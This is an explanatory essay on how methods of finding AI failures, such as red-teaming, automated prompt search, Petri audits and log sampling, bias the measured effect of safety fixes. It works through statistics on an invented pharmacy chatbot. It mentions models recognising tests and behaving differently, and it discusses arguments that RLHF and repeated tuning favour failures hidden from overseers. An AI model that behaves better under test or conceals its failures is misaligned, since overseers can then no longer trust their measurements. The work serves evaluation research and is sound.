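# How the Search for AI Failures Affects Which Safety Fixes Appear to Work

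## What it means to find failures and test a fix

AI developers usually judge a safety fix by testing it on failures that someone has already found. The result depends on how that person searched as well as on the fix, because some kinds of failure are easier to find with one search method than with another.

Suppose an online pharmacy runs a chat assistant that must not recommend more of a medicine than the label allows. Testers spend two weeks trying to make it break that rule and collect 100 prompts that succeed. The developers then add a paragraph to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation) telling the assistant to quote the label and refer the customer to a pharmacist. When they run the 100 prompts again, 74 get an acceptable answer. The managers want to know whether dangerous answers to customers will also fall by about three quarters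 next month.

They may fall by much less, or by more, depending on how closely the 100 prompts resemble what customers type and how much chance affected the results of the first round of testing.

Researchers have shown different parts of this bias in separate studies. Some experiments change only how a test set is assembled, some studies try several fixes on different sets of failures, and a few compare test results with records of real use. Few experiments both vary the search for failures and compare several fixes, so a general claim about the bias has to combine findings from different kinds of studies.

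### The terms

A *failure* is an output or action of an AI system that breaks a stated standard of safe behaviour. For example, a pharmacy's AI assistant fails when it tells a customer to take twelve tablets a day of a painkiller whose labelled maximum is eight.

A *discovery method* is a procedure for finding failures. In the pharmacy example, it was two weeks of *red-teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. The *failure set* is the collection of prompts, scenarios or episodes that the discovery method produces and that developers then use to test a fix. The pharmacy's failure set is its list of 100 prompts.

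An *intervention* is a change that developers make to reduce failures, such as the new paragraph in the system prompt, further safety training or a filter on outgoing messages. The *measured effect* is the reduction in failures that an intervention produces on a given failure set, in this case 74 per cent. It depends on both the intervention and the set, so the same paragraph could easily have a different measured effect on 100 prompts from another source.

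The managers care about the *deployment distribution*, the mix of situations that arise in real use, with their true frequencies. For a pharmacy, that might be thousands of questions about deliveries and repeat prescriptions, fewer plain questions about doses, and hardly any of the elaborate role-play that a tester would try. Developers often misjudge this mix. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that people often use a live system quite differently from how its developers assumed, which exposes edge cases.

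A test also needs a *judge*, which is the person, rule or model that decides which answers count as failures. A pharmacist could read every answer, a script could search for tablet counts above the maximum, or a second language model could do the grading. These judges would not always agree, since the script would pass an answer that said "double your usual dose". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for, which they compare to an expert's ruling on whether a response violates a written policy. Testers seldom have that ruling available. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report from Microsoft's red team that model judges work well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliably in specialised fields such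 as medicine, which would be a problem for the pharmacy.

A *held-out test* is a test that its owners keep away from the people who design or tune the intervention. Suppose a second tester had collected 30 more prompts and kept them secret until the new paragraph was final, so that the developers could not have worded it to suit those prompts. Such tests can leak even if nobody cheats. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that models trained on ever more of the internet may already have seen the test items. Even if the 30 prompts stay secret, they will be biased in the same direction as the first tester's 100 if both testers searched in the same way.

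*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. A model might recognize a test when a "customer" writes in polished paragraphs and asks ten dosage questions in a row. It may then behave differently, which *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes as a growing concern as models become more capable. The danger for anyone testing a fix is that the assistant may follow the new paragraph more carefully under test than it does with real customers.

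### Six ways of finding failures

The failures a search finds depend on what the testers are equipped to look for. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a bank that hires people to test its vault. If the bank fears cat burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope, but if it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault, it gives them personnel files, because lockpicks would only make the staff suspicious. AI testers make a similar choice when they set a *threat model*, a description of the system, its weak points and the circumstances in which someone might exploit or stumble on them. CSET observes that the threat model determines which tests are allowed and what counts as a harmful output. It therefore affects the failure set through both the prompts that testers try and the standard they use to judge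 the answers.

The table lists the main methods for finding failures. Its last two columns give the tendencies expected from how each method works, but the direct evidence for them is uneven.

| Discovery method | Who or what does the looking | Tends to over-represent | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | Specialists or members of the public, working to a brief | Deliberate attacks; failures close to the testers' own expertise, language and culture | Accidents that befall ordinary users; topics outside the brief |
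| Automated prompt search | A program or attacking model that generates and rewrites prompts until the target fails | Prompt forms that the program can produce and its scorer can recognise; many variants of one weakness | Harms that only an expert would recognise; attacks that combine several parts of a larger system |
| Adversarial filtering of test items | A test builder who runs a large pool of items past a model and keeps those it gets wrong | Weak points of the model that did the filtering, along with items it got wrong by chance | Kinds of failure absent from the pool; failures peculiar to other models |
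| Model-run behavioural audits, such as Petri | An auditor model that acts out scenarios from human-written instructions | Behaviours that the instructions name, often in dramatic settings | Failures in technical settings too complex to simulate; behaviour that a model shows only when nothing hints at a test |
| Sampling of real conversations | Analysts or models that read a sample of usage logs | Common failures among present users | Rare failures; future uses; failures that depend on outside systems which have since changed |
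| User complaints and incident reports | Users, staff, journalists and other people affected | Visible, upsetting harms that people readily blame on the system | Harms that nobody notices, or that the user rather likes |

Human red-teaming varies considerably between exercises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available can all change the results, including which risks the exercise covers. A CSET explainer adds less obvious influences, including a tester's mood that day. Involving a wider range of testers helps with some of these problems. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red-teaming, in which people with no training in attacks test a system under controlled conditions, as a way to find uses and cultural or linguistic failures that experts may not think of.

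Bullwinkel and colleagues write that most AI safety researchers assume an adversary and so overlook the ways systems fail by accident, although they think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it. Their team plays innocent users as well as adversaries. In one exercise, its members held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as a person in distress. In another, they asked an image generator for "a secretary" and "a boss" to see which genders it would draw.

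PyRIT, the open-source toolkit that Microsoft's red team built, lets users test far more prompts than they could by hand. It supplies stock prompts, converters that re-encode them, ready-made attack strategies and automatic scorers. But a large number of prompts can mislead. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the prompts in a test collection often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. A model tends to respond similarly to related prompts, so 500 of them may be only as informative as a much smaller number of unrelated ones. Likewise, if a program finds one trick and rephrases it 60 times, it adds 60 items to the failure set but perhaps only one weakness, and a fix that blocks that trick will look highly effective.

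Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, shows how a model-run audit works. A researcher first writes a seed instruction in ordinary language. One sample seed asks the auditor to pose as a hospital administrator, give the target model a patient's case, and leave within its reach a settings file that would switch off the hospital's oversight of its recommendations. The auditor, itself a language model, then invents the messages, files and tools, watches what the target does, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript, by default on 36 dimensions. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so the search starts from the seeds people write. It also reports that the auditor may struggle to simulate complicated software, and that many transcripts contain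 clues that the scenario is a test, such as messages dated 2024 when the target's training data runs later than that.

Methods that start from real use avoid much of this guesswork. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that tests before release are most useful when they cover the situations a model will actually face and do not require evaluators to foresee every failure mode. It names tool use as the hardest case, because a faithful replay may need outside data from the time of the original conversation. For example, to replay a conversation about whether a medicine was in stock, the pharmacy would need its stock database as it was that day. Complaints can reveal failures without replay or foresight, but only if somebody notices that something went wrong. A customer who is told the wrong dose in a warm and confident tone has no reason to complain,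 at least at first.

### Existence, frequency and effect

Whether the assistant ever recommends an overdose, how often it does so, and whether the new paragraph makes it do so less often are separate questions. Red-teaming developed to answer the first. Chouldechova and colleagues describe how it traditionally gave qualitative information about which weaknesses a system has and which attacks exploit them, but now increasingly produces attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of attacks or harmful goals for which a judge declares success. People then use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a mitigation worked.

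Petri's use has shifted in the same way. Anthropic wrote at its release that the tool was not primarily a benchmark. Two months later, in *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced a companion tool and wrote that Petri "is for exploration" and Bloom "is for measurement". Yet Anthropic has also used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare how each new model behaves across a range of scenarios. There is nothing wrong with that, but a set of scenarios has to meet higher standards for comparing models than for finding examples of failure.

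One reproducible example is enough to show that a failure exists. A search that finds nothing shows less, and sources disagree about how much less. CSET compares such a search to a failed attempt to open a bank vault, which it treats as evidence that the bank's security works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, stating that bugs often escape detection, particularly when a red team has little access or few resources, so a lack of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low. To judge an empty result, Kaur suggests running the same search on a reference model known to have the failure and on one known to be acceptable, and counting how often it reports the failure in each. If it nearly always does so for the first and rarely for the second, finding nothing in another model is evidence that the failure is absent. Kaur writes that laboratories often build suitable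 reference models, but almost none report these rates.

A failure rate depends on which attempts are counted, and red-teamers can count them in several ways. The simplest is to repeat one prompt. A model can respond differently each time, so Bullwinkel and colleagues sent each of their gender-bias prompts to the image generator 50 times. This shows how the model responds to those prompts, but not how many users would send similar ones. Bloom covers more situations by generating many scenarios around one behaviour, then reports the share of conversations that a judge scores at 7 or more out of 10. The scenarios are still artificial, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the true prevalence of a behaviour in a model is generally unknown.

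The measured failure rate can depend on whether testers count prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. The card reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of the prompts. Users receive individual responses, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640.

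Yu and colleagues propose estimating a model's failure rate in use by multiplying the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse in a test by the share of real queries that fall in the same category. Claude 3 Haiku, another earlier Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of the self-harm prompts in one benchmark. About 5 in 10,000 queries in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, belonged to that category. Multiplying that share by the 2.2 per cent of prompts the model did not refuse gives roughly one unrefused request per 100,000 queries. This estimate is a clear improvement on the refusal rate alone, but it assumes that the benchmark's prompts represent what people actually type. That assumption is hard to accept when a search has selected the prompts for difficulty.

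**Effect.** The meaning of a claim about a fix depends on which two rates it compares. Chouldechova and colleagues separate three kinds of claim, which the pharmacy example illustrates. "Of these 100 prompts, 74 no longer produce an overdose" is descriptive, and is uncontroversial if the judge is sound. "The paragraph prevents about three quarters of overdose advice to customers" is inferential. It uses the 74 per cent to estimate the reduction across the deployment distribution, the target quantity that statisticians call the *estimand*. "The assistant is now safe enough" is evaluative, and needs both a good estimate and a view about how much harm is tolerable. It is easy to move from the descriptive claim to the others in a test report, because the same number appears in all of them.

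Every prompt in the pharmacy's failure set was included because it produced a failure before the fix, so the score starts at 100 failures out of 100 and cannot get worse. If the added paragraph causes a new mistake, such as quoting the adult label to the parent of a small child, testing on these prompts will miss it unless one of them happens to raise the subject. Nor will it show whether the assistant now sends customers to a pharmacist over ordinary questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that mitigations can introduce new risks, which is one reason they favour repeated rounds of attack and repair. To catch such side effects, the pharmacy would have to test the paragraph on questions the assistant used to answer correctly, which its testers had no reason to record.

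## Statistical theory: how the search for failures changes a measured effect

The pharmacy's new paragraph corrected the responses to 74 of the 100 failing prompts that its testers had collected. That figure could mislead the managers about the paragraph's effect on customers in five ways. The mix of failures in the set may differ from the mix that customers encounter. Some of the prompts may have failed the first time by chance. The paragraph may cause new failures on prompts that used to work, which the set doesn't include. The developers may have tried several paragraphs and kept the one with the best score. Finally, the paragraph may have made failures harder to notice without preventing them.

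The worked examples use invented numbers to show how each bias arises and how large it could get. Measuring how large each bias usually is requires experiments and deployment data.

### The wrong mix of failures

Suppose the assistant recommends overdoses in two situations. In one, a user sets up an elaborate role-play about a doctor who prescribes freely. In the other, a customer asks about taking a cold remedy on top of a painkiller, and the assistant overlooks that both contain the same ingredient. The testers spent most of their two weeks on role-play, so 80 of their 100 prompts use role-play and 20 are combination questions. Among the overdose recommendations that customers receive, 10 per cent come from role-play and 90 per cent from combination questions.

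Those real proportions depend on how often a situation arises and how often the assistant fails in it. If role-play makes up 0.2 per cent of conversations and produces an overdose half the time, it causes one failure per 1,000 conversations. If combination questions make up 9 per cent and the assistant fails on one in ten of them, they cause nine. A failure can therefore be easy to provoke and still account for little of the harm.

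The developers have two candidate fixes.

| | Role-play overdoses removed | Combination overdoses removed | Measured effect on the 100 prompts | Effect in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix X | 90% | 10% | 74% | 18% |
| Fix Y | 20% | 70% | 30% | 65% |

To put the calculation in general form, let wₖ be the share of kind k in the failure set, pₖ its share among failures in real use, and rₖ the proportion of that kind that the fix removes. Adding over all the kinds gives

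measured effect = Σ wₖrₖ

true effect = Σ pₖrₖ

For fix X, the first sum is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the second is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Developers who relied only on their own prompts would choose X, which would leave customers with 82 per cent of the original overdoses, whereas Y would leave 35 per cent.

The bias is the difference between the two sums, Σ (wₖ − pₖ)rₖ. With two kinds, it simplifies to (w₁ − p₁)(r₁ − r₂), the mismatch in the mix multiplied by the difference in the fix's effect on the two kinds. This gives 0.7 × 0.8 for X, an overstatement of 56 points, and 0.7 × (−0.5) for Y, an understatement of 35 points. Because the same 100 prompts produce errors in opposite directions, the pharmacy cannot correct for the bias by reducing every red-team result by a standard amount.

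If either factor is zero, the bias disappears. A fix that removes the same proportion of every kind of failure gets an accurate score on any mix. Switching off all dosage advice might come close to that. The ranking of two fixes is more reliable than their scores, because it can change only when each fix is better at a different kind of failure. Here X scores higher whenever role-play makes up more than about 46 per cent of the failures. If X had removed a larger share of both kinds, it would have scored higher on every mix.

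Testers can also correct the mix afterwards by *reweighting*, which means counting each failure of kind k with the weight pₖ/wₖ. Each role-play prompt then counts as one eighth of a failure (0.1/0.8) and each combination prompt as 4.5 failures (0.9/0.2). Fix X corrects 72 role-play prompts and 2 combination prompts, which count as 9 failures each after reweighting. The total is 18 out of 100, which is the true effect.

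Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because nearly the whole result now depends on 20 prompts. The estimate for fix Y is 65 per cent, plus or minus about 18 points at 95 per cent confidence. The 100 prompts give about as much precision as 25 prompts drawn in the right proportions.

A bigger difficulty is that the pharmacy must know pₖ, and before release it has no customers to learn it from. The prompts of each kind must also resemble the real cases. If the combination prompts all concern cold remedies while customers mostly ask about sleeping tablets, the estimate may be wrong even with the correct weights.

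Weighting cannot correct for kinds of failure that are missing from the set altogether. Suppose such kinds make up 30 per cent of real failures and fix Y removes 65 per cent of the rest. Y would then remove between 45.5 per cent of all real failures, if it does nothing for the missing kinds, and 75.5 per cent, if it removes them all. This range assumes that Y does not make the missing kinds worse.

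### Bad luck in the first round

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt may enter the failure set because it nearly always causes a failure or because it happened to cause one when it was tested. Suppose the testers run 1,000 prompts once each. Of these, 900 are weak and cause a failure 5 per cent of the time, while 100 are strong and cause one 80 per cent of the time. On average, the testers will find 45 failures from the weak prompts and 80 from the strong ones, 125 in all.

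Now they run those 125 prompts again without changing anything. The 45 weak prompts produce about 2 failures and the 80 strong ones produce 64, for a total of about 66, so failures appear to have fallen by 47 per cent. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Anyone who selects cases for an extreme result selects partly for luck, which does not carry over to the next run.

In general, if f is a prompt's chance of causing a failure, the share of selected prompts that fail again is the average of f² over the whole pool divided by the average of f. Here that is 0.06625/0.125, or 53 per cent. The drop disappears only when every prompt in the pool either always fails or never fails.

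This could explain much of the pharmacy's result. Suppose its 100 prompts came from a pool like this one, and the new paragraph halves every prompt's chance of causing an overdose. About 26 or 27 of the 100 would fail again, so the developers would report a reduction of 73 or 74 per cent, although the true reduction is 50 per cent. Fix X also scored 74 per cent, but luck played no part in its score. The managers cannot tell from the score alone which of these explanations applies, or whether both do.

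Testers can correct for this with an *untreated control rerun*, which means running the same prompts again through the old version of the assistant at the same time as the new one. In the pool of 1,000, the old version would fail on about 66 of the 125 selected prompts and the new one on about 33, which gives the correct figure of a 50 per cent reduction in failures. Running each version several times would reduce the random variation in the comparison.

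Admitting only prompts that have failed twice reduces the false improvement but does not eliminate it. The set shrinks from 125 prompts to 66, and about 51 of those fail on a third run with no fix, which leaves a false improvement of 23 per cent. Further rounds of confirmation cannot bring it below 20 per cent, because even the strong prompts fail only 80 per cent of the time.

Developers can also reduce the randomness by setting the model to give its most probable answer every time. The same danger can still return, because a borderline prompt may flip from failure to success when any text is added to the system prompt, whatever the text says. A stricter control would give the old version an irrelevant paragraph of the same length, as a drug trial gives some patients a placebo.

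Even a good control corrects only for luck, not for the larger share of strong prompts in the selected set. A fix that stops every weak prompt from failing but does nothing about the strong ones would cut expected failures across all 1,000 prompts from 125 to 80, or by 36 per cent. On the 125 selected prompts, the control rerun would have 66 failures and the treated run 64, so the fix would appear almost worthless. To measure its effect across the pool, the testers would have to run the model with and without the fix on a fresh random sample of all 1,000 prompts, including those that did not fail before.

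### Failures that only the new version has

The pharmacy collected its prompts from the old assistant's failures, so they miss mistakes that only the new assistant makes. Suppose the search found all 100 of the old assistant's failures, and the fix removes 60 of them but causes 50 new ones on other prompts. The measured reduction is 60 per cent, but the total number of failures has fallen only from 100 to 90, or 10 per cent.

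The direction of the bias depends on which version the testers searched. If they had searched the new version instead, they would have found its 90 failures, only 40 of which the old version shared. The fix would then appear to have more than doubled the number of failures, from 40 to 90. Combining the two searches gives 150 distinct prompts. The old version fails on 100 of these and the new version on 90, which shows the true reduction of 10 per cent.

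Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, writes that attempts to fix a software fault commonly introduce new ones. Even when a repair succeeds, he writes, nobody knows the "size" of the fault it removed, so the gain in reliability is uncertain. Adding a paragraph to a system prompt seems at least as risky as changing one line of code, because the model reads that paragraph before every conversation, including the thousands about deliveries.

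The remedy is to search the new version with the same effort as the old. Testers can repeat the red-teaming exercise, or run both versions on prompts chosen without looking at either version's answers. The second option takes less work and makes it easy to count how many answers got worse as well as how many got better, but it may miss rare failures. A repeat exercise may miss new failures if the testers reuse the tricks that worked before.

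### Choosing the best of many results

Developers rarely write only one paragraph. Suppose they write 20, each of which truly prevents half of the failures, and test each on 100 prompts. The scores will vary by chance around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above 50 per cent, so the best-scoring paragraph will appear to prevent roughly 59 per cent of failures. With 100 paragraphs, that figure would be about 62 or 63 per cent.

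That calculation treats the 20 errors as independent. If all the paragraphs are tested on the same 100 prompts, an unusually easy set raises every score, and the winner's advantage over the others will be smaller. Near-duplicate prompts make the advantage larger. If 100 rephrasings carry only as much information as 25 unrelated prompts, the standard deviation rises to 10 points and the winner's expected score rises to about 69 per cent.

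This also happens when some paragraphs are better than others. If their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the noise in the test, the winner among 20 will have a measured effect of about 63 per cent on average and a true effect of about 57. Testing helps the developers pick a better-than-average paragraph, but half of its measured lead is luck.

Scoring the winner on prompts that were not used to choose it gives an unbiased estimate of its performance on that kind of prompt. This is the main statistical reason for a held-out test. The test removes only the bias from choosing the winner and does not correct for a wrong mix of prompts.

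The same arithmetic applies to a developer who tests one fix on 20 failure sets and publishes the most favourable result. A reader who sees only that result cannot correct for the selection, because the correction depends on how many sets the developer tried.

### Fixes that hide failures

A search finds only some of the failures that exist, and a fix can change how many it finds. Suppose the old assistant produces 100 dangerous answers in a month and the pharmacy's checking script catches half of them. The new paragraph reduces the true number to 80, but it also leads the assistant to write "double your usual dose" more often than "twelve tablets", so the script now catches only a quarter. The count on the managers' report falls from 50 to 20, a 60 per cent improvement, although the true number fell by only 20 per cent.

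The expected number of detected failures is the total number of failures multiplied by the detection rate. A count of 20 after a fix is compatible with 40 failures if the detection rate is still 50 per cent, or with 200 if it has fallen to 10 per cent. In the second case, the fix has doubled the number of failures from 100 to 200.

*New Directions*, a 1999 web page by the software researcher Norman Fenton, makes the equivalent point about program modules. A module in which testers found few faults may just have been tested little, and the number of faults found before release does not, on its own, predict how many will appear afterwards. Fenton illustrates this with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with probabilities attached to the links between them. Given a complex design, inaccurate testing and heavy use, the network puts the probability that testing will find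 few defects at 75 per cent and the probability that users will meet many failures at 63 per cent. Because these probabilities come partly from expert judgement, they show that the pattern makes sense but not how common it is.

Hiding is a more serious problem when developers repeatedly select changes that lower the count. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) compares this to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon learn to make the software fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers notice no difference at first, and their experience probably gets worse over time as problems go unseen.

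Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same structure. In RLHF, people judge a model's responses and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. A response can earn a good rating because it is good or because the rater missed what was wrong with it. Training rewards both, so it favours mistakes that people systematically overlook. Wentworth stresses that this applies even to weak models and doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone. Engineers normally make technology safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He thinks RLHF stops them from seeing what goes wrong, so a later catastrophe could arrive without warning signs.

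He considers the objection that this argument proves too much, because real organisations reward hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that organisations do hide problems, which often come to light only after a disaster, but that with twentieth-century technology it was hard for a disaster to kill everyone. This answers the objection about extinction, but it also means accepting that people can live with a good deal of hiding when each accident is limited.

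Another objection is that the pharmacy's assistant did get safer, if the paragraph affected only the failures that the script used to catch. The script stopped catching 30 of those 50 failures because the assistant stopped making 20 of the mistakes and went on making 10 in a form the script misses. If the developers continued at the same ratio until the script caught nothing, they would have repaired about 33 of the original 100 failures and left 67 that the script misses. Whether that is a good outcome depends on the ratio of repairs to disguises and on how bad the remaining failures are. Wentworth's argument establishes that there is pressure toward hidden failures, but not how strong it is. He accepts that RLHF fixes some problems in the short term, but he doesn't estimate the ratio or the severity of the remaining failures.

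A further reply is that a failure hidden from one observer may be visible to another. If the pharmacist reads a random sample of conversations and the developers never tune the assistant to her verdicts, the tuning has not favored failures that she would miss. This seems to be the best practical answer, although it works less well if she shares the blind spots of the people who wrote the script. Wentworth's claim that RLHF is the only strategy he knows of that actively breaks the loop looks too strong. Developers who keep rewriting a system prompt until the failure count falls apply the same pressure as RLHF, more slowly. His more general warning about training away problems until they are no longer noticeable also covers this practice.

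A second finder also lets the pharmacy estimate how many dangerous answers both finders miss. Suppose that, after the fix, the script catches 20 dangerous answers, the pharmacist independently catches 40, and 10 appear on both lists. The script caught a quarter of the answers the pharmacist found, so it probably catches about a quarter of all dangerous answers, and the total is about 20 × 40/10 = 80. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the same answers are hard for both finders to catch, the overlap will be larger and the estimated total will be too low. With an overlap of 16, for example, the estimate would fall to 50.

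### What software testing theory adds

Software engineers argued about how to search for failures long before language models existed. In *debug testing*, testers look for inputs they expect to break a program. In *operational testing*, they draw inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in real use, and wait for failures. Some advocates of operational testing wanted to drop debug testing almost entirely, which alarmed experienced developers of systems such as flight control.

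Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, observed that earlier comparisons had mostly asked which method was more likely to find at least one failure. They asked instead how often the program would fail in use after the testers had fixed everything they found. Their unit is the *failure region*, a group of inputs that one change to the program would put right. If a program has m such regions, the expected failure rate after testing is

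Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

where the sum runs over all m regions. Here qᵢ is the probability that an input from real use falls in region i, dᵢ is the probability that a single test falls in it, and T is the number of tests. The term (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ is therefore the chance that all T tests miss the region. If they do, it remains in the program and contributes its full rate qᵢ. If even one test hits it, the developers repair it and it contributes nothing. In operational testing, dᵢ equals qᵢ, because the tests follow the pattern of use.

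A search tends to fill a failure set in proportion to the detection rates dᵢ, while customers encounter failures in proportion to the failure rates qᵢ. Converted to percentages, these rates are the shares w and p in the pharmacy example. The shares match if the ratio dᵢ/qᵢ is the same for every failure; otherwise, the failure set has the wrong mix.

Suppose, using new invented numbers, that the pharmacy's assistant has one combination-question failure that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and 200 role-play weaknesses that each occur in 1 of every 10 million. A red-team prompt has a 0.2 per cent chance of triggering any given role-play weakness and a 0.01 per cent chance of triggering the combination failure. After 1,000 prompts, the testers will on average have found and repaired about 173 role-play weaknesses, and the expected failure rate in use will have fallen by 11 per cent.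 If they had instead read 1,000 random conversations and repaired what they found, they would probably have found at most one problem, but the expected failure rate would have fallen by 62 per cent.

Frankl and colleagues call this situation the "debugger's nightmare", because debugging appears to succeed but does no real good. In one of their examples, a program has six failure regions, one of which causes failures at ten times the rate of each of the others. With six tests, a debug tester who has a 50 per cent chance of catching each small region has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one region, compared with 9 per cent for operational testing. Yet the debug tester is less likely to bring the program to the target failure rate of 1 per cent, with a 4 per cent chance compared with 6 per cent. The average failure rate is slightly lower after debug testing, at 1.24 per cent compared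 with 1.44 per cent, so the better method depends on whether the developer cares about the average or about meeting the target.

The result can also depend on how long testing continues. In another of their examples, debug testing is good at finding one large problem and poor at finding 19 small ones. After 400 tests, it leaves the program with a lower expected failure rate than operational testing does. Operational testing catches up at about 1,318 tests and is well ahead by 10,000. The authors call this case contrived and its early advantage marginal.

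The model makes assumptions that favor both methods and would not hold in practice. It assumes that repairs never create new failures and that testers notice every failure they trigger, which rules out two of the ways the pharmacy's score could mislead. It also assumes that a program always gives the same result for the same input, so luck in the first round plays no part. A language model can pass and fail on the same prompt, so analyzing one would require a version in which one observed failure does not guarantee a repair. Even under these favorable assumptions, the mismatch between detection and use is enough to produce the debugger's nightmare.

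Frankl and colleagues also assume in their model that everyone who sees a given failure will make the same repair. They consider this unrealistic, because how a tester found a failure influences the tester's guess about its cause. This matters for AI because the search can then distort the fix itself as well as its measured effect. For example, a developer who sees overdoses only in role-play may write a paragraph against role-play, when the assistant's real weakness is that it does not check ingredients.

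Operational testing can hardly find rare failures. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the pharmacy would have to read about 30 million of them. For systems that must almost never fail, Frankl and colleagues conclude that debug testing offers the only hope of further improvement. But debug testing cannot show how reliable the system has become, and the testers' hunches may not match the actual failures. Both methods may miss some failures. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly in every laboratory test but caused harm that took decades of use to appear. In the formula, the detection rate for such a failure is zero, so more tests make no difference.

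The best-known evidence on how many faults are that rare comes from Edward Adams, who studied design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), a third of the reports concerned faults expected to cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years. These faults were found only because IBM had so many machines running. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from fixing a fairly small number of faults that caused frequent failures and that users met early. For faults that surfaced later, he thought a typical customer would do better to wait for a problem than to install every fix, partly because fixes can introduce new errors.

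This evidence is old and comes from one company's conventional software, so the failures of language models may not follow the same distribution. It remains a standard reference partly because there is little comparable evidence. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that most fault data do not record how much people used the software, and that Adams had this information because IBM charged customers by machine usage.

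### When the user is an attacker

Weighting failures by their frequency in ordinary use makes sense for accidents, but it faces a serious objection when failures are deliberately caused. An attacker looks for a prompt that works, rather than drawing prompts at random, and then uses it as often as he likes. A weakness that ordinary customers would hit once in 10 million conversations can become the most common failure in the logs a day after somebody publishes it. By this argument, red-teamers are right to ignore everyday frequencies, and the 200 role-play repairs were worth making.

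The objection is correct about attackers, and it changes the quantity we need to estimate. Suppose both routes to an overdose worked every time before the fix, and an attacker can choose between them. A fix then protects only as well as its lowest removal rate. Fix X removes 90 per cent of role-play failures but only 10 per cent of combination failures, so the attacker switches to combination questions and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Against fix Y, the attacker uses role-play and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Neither fix is much use, and X's score of 74 per cent on the red team's prompts is even further from the truth for attackers than it was for customers.

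Repeated attempts can offset much of a fix's benefit. If a fix lowers a trick's success rate from 50 per cent per attempt to 5 per cent, it removes nine tenths of the failures per attempt. But an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts still has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Which aim should come first depends on the harm. A prankster who talks a pharmacy's assistant into an absurd prescription usually does little harm, while a customer who asks about taking two medicines together may follow bad advice. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, one successful attempt to get that help could outweigh any number of ordinary mistakes. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that their model accounts only for how often failures occur, not for their consequences, and suggest applying it separately to each level of severity. Developers can also multiply each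 share pₖ by the average harm of that kind of failure. In the pharmacy example, fix X becomes the better choice if a role-play overdose does more than about eight times as much harm as a combination overdose.

A wrong mix of failures therefore remains a problem under attack, but reweighting them by how often they occur in ordinary use no longer solves it. Coverage matters most, because an attacker may choose a kind of failure that the testers never tried, even if it makes up a tiny share of any sensible average. A search can show that an attack works, but when it finds no better attack, a more skilled attacker still might.

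Testers still need a control rerun because of regression to the mean: a prompt that caused a failure by luck will still appear to improve without any fix. The only change is in what they should count. If an attacker can try each prompt 50 times, testers should try each prompt 50 times on both the old and new versions, then compare how many prompts cause at least one failure. By that standard, even a weak prompt that causes a failure 5 per cent of the time is dangerous.

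One-sided selection is a bigger problem when there is an attacker. The pharmacy could tolerate a few new failures if customers seldom met them, but an attacker needs only one new route that is easier than the old ones, and a test set that contains only old failures cannot reveal that route.

Choosing the best of many results introduces bias when developers do it with fixes, but a test should simulate an attacker who tries 20 tricks and keeps the best. Both the chosen fix and the chosen trick still need a fresh test, because the best of many noisy results will tend to exaggerate how well the fix or trick works.

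Hidden failures also remain, and attackers can exploit them. The pharmacy's script may pass an answer that says "double your usual dose", but a person who was trying to get that answer can recognise it. The managers' report would show 20 failures while 80 remained for an attacker to find.

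## Experiments that change only how a test set is built

The pharmacy example shows how the choice of prompts can change a result, but its numbers are made up. Researchers have measured the same effect with real models. In the cleanest experiments, they keep the models and the task fixed and change only how they choose or collect the test items.

The main experiments date from 2021 and compare language models rather than safety fixes. The models were released between 2018 and 2021 and are far weaker than current ones. Newer studies repeat parts of these experiments, but none published by late 2026 appears to apply the full design to a safety benchmark or a group of safety fixes.

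### Filtering out the easy items

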